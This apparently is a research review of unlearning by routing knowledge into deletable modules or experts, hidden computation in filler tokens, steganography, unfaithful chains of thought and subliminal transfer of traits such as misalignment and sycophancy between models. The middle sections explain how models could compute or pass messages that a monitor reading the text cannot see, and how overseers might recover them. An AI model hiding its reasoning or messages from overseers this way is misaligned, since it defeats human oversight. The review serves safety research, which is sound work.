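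A model can also perform badly on a subject that it could quickly relearn. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology, the masked model needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, as many as a strictly filtered model. A weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for the target subject, needed only 13 million. The 92 million tokens amount to about two-thirds of the biology text in the training set, so most of the knowledge was missing from the masked model. But its biology loss at first fell faster than that of a weakly filtered model with the same general ability, so some of the removal was shallower.

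Strict masking also makes the full model worse at biology, even before anyone deletes the block. Because labelled biology text could change only a small part of the network, the full model learned biology as if it had lost 85 percent of its training compute. Sharing more parameters reduced this loss to 30 percent, but more biology knowledge then leaked into the public model, and removal was 88 percent complete instead of 99.

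Models this small can't answer questions about dangerous capabilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured only loss. Biology was probably easier to isolate than a hazardous subject, which would make up far less of the training text. Deletion does not stop a model from using information a user puts in the prompt.

### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers add a small MLP module to every layer for each restricted subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updates that subject's modules, and in the main experiment it also updates the shared parameters half the time. The researchers allow this leakage because it makes the full model more competent.

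With accurate labels, the design closely matched filtering at every size from 50 million parameters up. So did a simpler method that first trains a model without the restricted text and then adds a small adapter for each subject. Routing outperformed both when half the labels were missing. After deletion, the 800-million-parameter model predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for both alternatives. Much of predicting such text is predicting ordinary English, so the 60 percent figure does not mean that the model kept most of its virology. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested this directly. They also do not know whether the separation survives instruction tuning, and they ran only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

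All these methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to move knowledge within already trained mixture-of-experts models of 26 to 35 billion parameters. They add eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. They then update only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text, with two extra losses that train the router to separate the two kinds of text. Finally, they delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the rest.

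The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| As above, but with the new experts back in place during fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

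Deleting the new experts alone left all three models far above chance. Those experts do matter, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, and deleting the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect. But the old experts and the shared parameters also kept much of the knowledge. Gradient masks control where a model stores new knowledge, while existing knowledge fades only partly.

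Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row because fine-tuning the original model after RMU alone brought its score back to between 71.5 and 81.0 percent. In the last row, however, the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached, so they store much of the relearned knowledge, and then deletes them before release. Anyone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without those experts, which is closer to the fourth row. In that row, fine-tuning on general instructions, without any life-science subsets, returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their scores before RMU. This suggests that RMU had only suppressed the remaining knowledge.

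### Whether experts separate knowledge by themselves

A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into blocks called experts. If each expert handled one subject, a developer could remove knowledge of a subject by deleting its experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found little such division in a standard model with 14 billion parameters. When they kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 points. Many experts specialised in features such as prepositions and punctuation, which occur in every subject.

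The researchers then trained a model in which all the tokens of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Keeping only a quarter of its experts lowered its score by just 1 point. This shows that a few experts are enough for a subject. But to remove biology, a developer needs the remaining experts to perform badly on it, and the test does not measure that.

Researchers disagree about what experts in ordinary models specialise in. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports evidence of subject-specific experts in ten models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) finds narrower roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that the router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts, whatever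 makes the vectors similar. It also reports that texts on unrelated subjects could use almost the same experts in deeper layers.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a convincing way to reconcile these findings. In six models, they selected the 6.25 percent of neurons that contributed most to each of nine kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. This suggests that individual neurons specialise, rather than whole experts. Deleting the experts with an unusually high share of a subject's neurons would also remove neurons for other subjects, and it would miss some of the neurons exclusive to that subject, since these experts held only 66 to 83 percent of them.

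Even different languages can share many of the same experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that a Nemotron model used 73.4 percent of its experts about equally for Hebrew and English, compared with 43.8 percent for a Qwen model.

Training choices account for some of this mixing. Developers train models to use all experts evenly, and enforcing this within each text spreads tokens on one subject across many experts. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. Balancing over more texts at once let experts specialise more by language without making their use less even. The balancing method mattered much less than the number of texts.

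*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports a similar result for single facts. Researchers switched off the experts that seemed responsible for a fact in GLM-4.5-Air. The model lost the fact in every language in 69 of 381 cases. In the other 82 percent, it could still answer correctly in at least one language.

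## Generated text that carries more than its words say

A developer who cannot confine knowledge to one part of a network can still monitor what the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the chain of thought reflects the computation behind the answer. It can fail to do so in three ways, which people often confuse.

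| Case | What a reader sees | What the text conveys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A plausible explanation | A wrong or incomplete account of the computation |
| Filler-token computation | Dots, or counting from 1 to 100 | Nothing, because the text is the same for every problem |
| Steganography | Ordinary text | A hidden message, for a reader who can decode it |

Only steganography puts extra information into the words themselves. With filler tokens, such as dots, the extra information is in the network's vectors at those positions, so copying the dots into another program would lose it.

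### Reasoning that misdescribes the computation

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews several studies of unfaithful reasoning. Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the worked examples of a prompt and found that models gave plausible explanations that did not mention it. Chen and colleagues later gave hints to models trained to reason in writing. In some settings, when the models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time, though the rate was much higher in others.

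*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal vectors with its written words as the reasoning proceeds. The two follow more similar paths when the reasoning is faithful, particularly near the end.

Emmons and colleagues argue that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they can solve only by writing out the steps. How far an overseer can rely on the text therefore depends partly on how much a model can compute without writing anything meaningful.

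### What extra positions make possible

A chain of thought records intermediate results and also gives the network more positions at which to compute. Replacing the chain of thought with filler tokens removes the recorded results but keeps the extra positions.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, describe a problem for which extra token positions are enough, even if every token is a dot. The input is a list of two-digit numbers, and the question is whether any three of them add up to 00 when we add each digit separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. Suppose the list is 05, 75, 22 and 13. These numbers form six pairs, so six dots can each add one pair. One dot adds 22 and 13 to get 35. In the next layer, that dot attends to 75, which cancels 35 because 3 + 7 and 5 + 5 both end in 0. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

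The dots can do this work in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another, because a result computed in one layer can pass only to later layers. Writing the result out gets around this limit because the model reads it again from the first layer, but a dot can't carry the result back this way because it is the same token whatever the model has computed. A transformer with a reasonable number of dots can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Pfau and colleagues suggested that dots still let a transformer solve more problems within this class. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) cites a later paper by London and Kanade, which reports that such tokens strictly increase what a transformer of fixed depth can express.

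Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters on this problem. It reached perfect accuracy with dots and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only from specially designed training data. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) studied a similarly trained model and recovered the missing steps from other tokens that the model ranked highly while producing filler.

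### Gains in large models

Early commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that some later models, starting with Claude Opus 3, benefit from them without any special training. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, filler raised its score from 45 to 51 percent on competition maths problems and from 47 to 59 percent on generated arithmetic. Repeating the problem helped about as much. But filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53 to 32 percent, while repetition raised it to 68 percent.

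Brauer and colleagues tested models with public weights, which let them examine the models' internals. They used four kinds of question, each with intermediate values they could check. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
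| Letters | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| Equations | If b = 50 and c = 2b − 21, what is 2c − 29? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

Kimi K2.5 is trained to reason in writing, but Brauer and colleagues suppressed that reasoning for the test. The figures reported for the model use whichever filler worked best, which slightly exaggerates the gains, but with 1,000 questions per condition the gains are too large to be due to chance. The model also benefited when it wrote the filler itself. Among attempts that followed the required format, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 percent to 39 percent with dots and 46 percent with counting.

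### What the filler positions contain

In DeepSeek V3, filler changes how information reaches the answer. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8 percent, in layer 40. With 100 dots as filler, that attention falls to 3 or 4 percent, and the dots receive 18 percent. The dots attend to the question and to one another.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the dots contain. This method applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens that vector would favour. In the two-fact task, the first number (74 for tungsten) was clearest at early filler positions and the second (6 for carbon) at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the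 facts but failed to add them.

On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered without filler, but spread over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler computation therefore looks more like an ordinary single pass with extra positions than like an unwritten chain of thought. This fits the theory, although the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

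The logit lens shows that the values are present. To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses them, Brauer and colleagues replaced the attention keys and values at the filler positions of one question (the target) with those from another (the donor), then checked how highly the model ranked the donor's answer.

| Task | Pairs | Rank before | Rank after | Model gave the donor's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
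| One fact | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| Equations | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |

In the one-fact task, the two questions shared the number to be added, so the donor's answer could replace the target's only if the donor's fact reached the answer position. The filler positions clearly influence the answer but rarely determine it alone, probably in part because the model can also use the target's question, which is still in its context.

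A more precise test used pairs of two-fact questions that differed only in the first fact. Copying all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens had often found the first number moved it up 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up only 12. The logit lens had therefore found positions that affect the answer. Periods can store the content of a sentence in a similar way, but these filler positions contain results that appear nowhere in the text.

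### Recovering the hidden steps

An overseer would not know the intermediate values in advance, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that needs no labels or training. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers and subtracts each token's average score across all questions, which removes tokens that always score high. It then sums the scores across positions and layers and gives the top 50 tokens to another language model, the judge, which guesses what the first model was computing. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

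With the best judge, the procedure recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of correctly answered questions across the four tasks. For two-fact questions, it had to identify both numbers.

| Both numbers identified (%) | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top two numbers in the list, no judge | 35.2 | 74.1 |
| Judge with the full list | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| Judge with numbers only | 36.4 | 73.1 |
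| Judge with the two correct numbers replaced | 39.2 | 28.2 |

The judge relied on words in the list, such as the names of elements, to choose the right numbers. The last row shows that it did more than select from the list, although Brauer and colleagues conclude otherwise. It often named both numbers even after the researchers had replaced them, presumably because it saw the element names and knew their atomic numbers. Those names also came from the hidden vectors, so the vectors still carried the information, but the judge's knowledge of chemistry supplied part of the result. On the equations, where words give no clues, the procedure found the middle value in about 82 percent of cases with or without a judge. Kimi K2.5 also did well without a judge, with both numbers ranked as the top two in 80.6 percent of its correct answers.

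These tasks suit such a method because each intermediate value is a number or a name. The logit lens can miss information that doesn't correspond to tokens in the vocabulary, and a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to read off a list of tokens. An outside overseer also can't use the procedure on a commercial model that gives access only to text.

### Whether extra computation explains the gain

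*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals and the digits of pi. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models, without and with counting as filler.

| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
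| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those answers, which probably left the easier problems.

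Filler evidently does more than add positions, because its content affects accuracy and can change the kind of response a model gives. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no worked examples helped it most when there were five or ten. For Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals cut accuracy from 90.6 percent to almost zero because the model produced long text instead of short answers.

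Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. On multiplication without worked examples, counting had raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent, and with the block in place accuracy was still 60.7 percent. The model could not have used the filler positions to work on the question, since no information about it could reach them. Their vectors were in effect constant, like the value vector of a sink that is the same in every prompt. The filler may have helped by changing where later positions attended, or by moving the answer further from the question.

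*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements even when meaningless tokens are placed before the question, where the causal mask prevents them from receiving any information about it. The paper attributes the gains to shifts in MLP activations. However, Brauer and colleagues found no benefit from filler before the question. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5, whose score rose by 1.6 points on multiplication and fell by 1.6 on arithmetic.

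Filler probably helps in more than one way, depending on the model and the task. The copying experiments show that DeepSeek V3 uses what it computes at the filler positions, but they do not measure how much of the improvement comes from that computation. Blocking the filler from the question on the same tasks would help measure that share.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler can support a calculation that the text gives no sign of. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but withhold the product if it was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products that it withheld from 33.5 to 44.5 percent without making it worse at multiplication. This is weak evidence of hidden multiplication, because a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit, so the model can decide without multiplying. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder conditions.

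### Messages hidden in ordinary content

Filler that is the same for every problem cannot carry a message, but ordinary text can carry one in its choice of words, because a writer can usually express the same meaning in several ways. A choice among four equally suitable words can distinguish four messages, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ten such choices can hold 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages.

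Real choices are rarely so free. Suppose that a writer would normally use one of the four words 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. If the hidden message must not change these frequencies, the choice can hold only its entropy,

0.7 · log₂(1/0.7) + 3 · 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits.

Capacity also depends on how the text changes before it reaches the reader. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) defines capacity as the highest rate at which a receiver can reliably recover a message despite an attacker who alters the content, with limits on how much the sender and the attacker may change. In the paper's model, the sender hides the message in the meaning, and the choice among equivalent expressions is random. Huo and Xiang prove that this is not always better than hiding the message in the symbols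 themselves.

Images can hide much more information than text can. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and few people would notice if each changed by one level out of 256. In Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler's *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), two networks learned to hide information in images this way, although nobody had intended it. One turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked real, but it also rewarded the second network for reconstructing the original photograph from the first network's map.

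These goals conflict, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the second network reproduced the dots exactly. The first network had encoded the missing detail in faint, fine-grained variations in the map.

Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. The fine variations were therefore the carrier, the part of the channel that can be removed to stop the transfer while leaving the intended content intact. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make the second network produce a chosen photograph, which suggests that this network was also learning to decode the hidden signal. *Adversarial Self-Defense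 for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) describes two changes to training that substantially reduced the hidden signal.

Steganography in language models matters most to an overseer if a model can use it to reason, which requires building on its own hidden text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models learn to hide a known message far more easily than to reason in hidden form. Without training, hidden reasoning was no better than answering without reasoning, except on one task that made hiding unusually convenient. Baherwani and colleagues also had largely negative results when they tried to train a model to work on one question inside its reasoning about another. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning of this kind in a production model.

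## Traits passed from one model to another through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In distillation, they train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, usually to get a smaller or cheaper version of the teacher. They can filter the teacher's text first to limit what the student learns. In subliminal learning, the student also acquires a trait of the teacher, such as a favourite animal, from data with no apparent connection to that trait.

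### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of its input) telling it to love owls. They then had it generate number sequences, removed any reference to owls, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1, without the owl prompt, on the numbers.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on numbers generated by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a teacher with no favourite. Preferences also passed through computer code. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training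 data. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Their largest changes involved politicians. A student of a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student of an unprompted teacher. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of number sequence, and it scored an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing. A subtler pattern must exist, since the students learned different things from the two datasets.

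### Why one training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud, Le and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, if both started from the same weights. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the calculation for a squared-error loss. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by Δ, and that the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's first step, with step size η, is then

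ηJᵀJΔ,

and the dot product of this step with Δ is η||JΔ||², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher unless Δ has no effect on the outputs in the training data. The subject of the data does not enter the calculation.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, p and q, which both start at 0. Its output on a number task is p + q, and its score for "owl" is q. The teacher's q rises to 1, which raises its number output to 1. A student trained only to match that number changes both weights equally and ends at p = q = 0.5, so its owl score also rises by 0.5. If another student's number output were p − q, the same training would end at p = 0.5 and q = −0.5, which would lower its owl score. Training on the same numbers can thus have opposite effects on models that differ internally.

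The theorem covers only one small step, and it concerns distance between weights rather than behaviour. It also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, in which the prompt changed the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

Madl tested the theory in small networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. A student with the same initial weights then learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, and it classified digits far better than chance even though it had never trained on them. Students that started from different weights did no better than chance.

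The amount of transfer depended on the kind of noise, and Madl could predict it before training from "coverage", the cosine between the student's first update and Δ. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's accuracy. With high-frequency noise, which Madl had expected to transfer little, the student reached 82.5 percent accuracy, close to the 81.5 percent predicted from coverage.

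### A steering vector in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for cases where a prompt gives the teacher its trait. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. They found that an animal prompt has much the same effect as adding one such vector. They calculated this vector as the average difference between the teacher's residual stream with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt.

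Removing this vector while the teacher generated numbers prevented almost all of the trait from reaching the student. Without this intervention, training shifted the student's residual stream in a similar direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed over half of the trait-related behaviour, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector directly to the original model never produced the preference, and neither did training on the numbers. The account also explains why the effect is mostly limited to copies of one model. A vector that makes a model favour owls has arbitrary side effects on the numbers it writes, and these side effects differ between models. Transfer through ordinary language may be less limited, since *Slow Decay and Silenced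 Expression* (2026) cites a finding that natural-language data can carry a trait between different architectures.

### Token entanglement and divergence tokens

Another explanation is token entanglement, a link between the scores of different tokens. The unembedding matrix gives each token a direction, and the token's score is the dot product of that direction with the final vector. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so many directions must overlap, as features do in superposition, and this overlap links the scores. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Zur and colleagues, who found that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and that prompting a model with "087" can make it favour owls.

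Suppose that the direction for "owl" is (1, 0) and the direction for "087" is (0.8, 0.6). If training moves the final vector by (0.8, 0.6), the score for "087" rises by 1 and the score for "owl" rises by 0.8. A researcher can break this link by orthogonalising the direction for "owl", which means subtracting the part that it shares with "087":

(1, 0) − 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

The same movement now changes the score for "owl" by 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.

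Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transferred when they excluded entangled tokens from the training data. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might write 4 where one that prefers cats would write 6. Leaving these positions out of the training loss removed most of the transfer.

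*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) supports the idea that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. In data from an owl teacher, five tokens per sequence accounted for 67 percent of the total difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts. But the first divergent token in each example does not fully explain the effect. When *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) masked only that token, with 60,000 examples, the measured trait fell from 8.5 to 7.1.

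These explanations are compatible, because the student can learn a steering vector from the signal in the divergence tokens.

### A word that filtering does not remove

Madl argues that the part of a network that carries a trait depends on the trait. In the digit network, the body carries it, meaning all the weights except the output matrix. In a language model, the overlap between directions in the unembedding matrix carries a preference for one word, while the body carries behaviour that depends on the situation.

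Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour a single word, such as "seven", and trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, with that word excluded from the loss. The probability that Pythia-410M assigned to "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. Across ten brand names, the probability of the excluded name rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original value.

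The student learned "seven" through related words. The teacher also gave more probability to "six", "eight" and "nine", whose directions overlap with that of "seven", so matching those probabilities raised "seven" too. When Madl also excluded the 100 closest tokens from the loss, the probability of "seven" fell from 0.49 to 0.03, but excluding equally common random tokens had no effect.

Madl then orthogonalised the direction for "seven" against its closest neighbours. The probability of "seven" fell below 0.001, but the model predicted ordinary text as well as before and could still learn the word from direct training. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Orthogonalising also shortens the direction for "seven", which could by itself lower the word's score. Madl ruled this out as the full explanation by leaving the direction unchanged and training a new student to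 give the neighbours more probability. This raised the probability of "seven" to as much as 0.13.

The models do not need a shared starting point for this kind of transfer. Words tend to have the same neighbours in separately trained models. The preference passed just as strongly from Pythia to RedPajama-3B, which another group had trained independently.

This experiment differs from the owl experiment in an important way, because the probabilities for "six" and "eight" are related to "seven". Madl also tried a design closer to the original, in which students trained on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite digit, with that digit again excluded from the loss. The digit's probability rose about 110-fold but reached only 0.017. Orthogonalising removed the increase. Entanglement therefore contributes to transfer through number sequences, but these results do not suggest that it is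 the main cause.

### Behaviour carried by the network's body

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right, gave a different result. Madl trained a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 1B and used it to teach a student model, excluding words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the loss. Madl measured how much the student's agreement with false claims rose beyond any rise in its agreement with true ones, so a student that said "yes" more often whether or not the claims were true would score zero. The student acquired 63 percent of the teacher's sycophancy, or 59 percent when Madl also excluded the neighbours of those words from the loss.

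Madl then exchanged parts between the student and the original model. The student's body kept the behaviour in full when combined with the original output matrix, while the original body with the student's output matrix showed almost none of it, so the body carries the behaviour in this case. The training prompts contained factual claims for the model to accept or reject, so the experiment does not show that sycophancy can pass through unrelated data. The evaluation also used only about 20 facts.

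| Carrier | Check before training | Check on the finished student | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body of the small digit network | Coverage predicts transfer well | Not tested | Not tested |
| Overlapping output directions | None reliable | A scan finds the favoured word | Orthogonalise that word's direction |
| Body of a language model | Coverage gives only a weak signal | A scan detects a change but cannot identify the behaviour | None found |

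The scan compares the student with others trained without the trait and ranks tokens by how abnormally their probability has risen. The auditor doesn't need to know the favoured word in advance. For each of two models, the scan ranked that word in the top five in all 32 students.

Storing the student's weights at lower precision throughout training weakened single-word preferences, from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia, but barely affected sycophancy. The audits also failed on a harmless stand-in for a policy that a model follows only under a hidden condition. A scan that finds no favoured words is therefore poor evidence that the student inherited no other traits.

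### Whether the effect is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction, giving

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

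Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo models.

The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned a wolf when asked for its favourite animal, after rank-32 training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

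| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt (%) | Tested with no prompt (%) | Tested with ChatGPT prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The strong preferences appear only when the training and test prompts match. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The student evidently learned something tied to the training prompt, which is much narrower than a general preference for the animal.

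Results also vary between open models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect in Gemma than in Qwen and almost none in Ministral-8B. Qwen even named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers meant to transmit a preference for them. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did.

The evidence supports calling the transfer of animal preferences in open models an artefact of LoRA, but "artefact" is too strong for the phenomenon as a whole. Madl trained whole networks without LoRA, though with richer training signals than lists of numbers. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders don't know whether the original GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA, and they can no longer fine-tune those models to run new tests. LoRA is also widely used, so an effect limited to it would still matter to many developers.

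### Related traits

A student may acquire a trait that resembles the teacher's more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this in October 2026 with sets of 30 colours, animals and cities. For each pair of teacher trait z and possible answer z′, they measured the average of

log(probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before training).

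Training on data from a teacher model that favoured emerald could raise another model's preference for "green" more than its preference for "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75 percent), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those cases, an answer from the same group as the trait, such as colours of a similar hue, gained more than the trait. Transfer clustered within groups in all five models tested. An auditor who checks only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss a related one.

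They also tried to predict the whole pattern of gains for students trained on number sequences. Adding the teacher's steering vector to the original model gave predictions that correlated with the real pattern at between 0.35 and 0.80, depending on the category. Two measures based on entangled numbers reached only −0.13 to 0.28. This favours the steering-vector account for ordinary number data.

Amjith and colleagues found that student models may acquire a topic from their teacher without acquiring its attitude to that topic. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat 39 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, since students of a crimson-hating teacher rarely named it as their favourite.

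Traits can pass to a student model even when the teacher does not write the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student generated its own text, a judge model scored it, and the judge's traits passed to the student through the scores. Removing the difference between the rewards from different judges stopped the transfer.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Most defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, avoid this by comparing students trained on different tasks from the same teacher. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while useful skills change them by amounts that vary with the task. It estimates the trait's direction as

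S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary across tasks.

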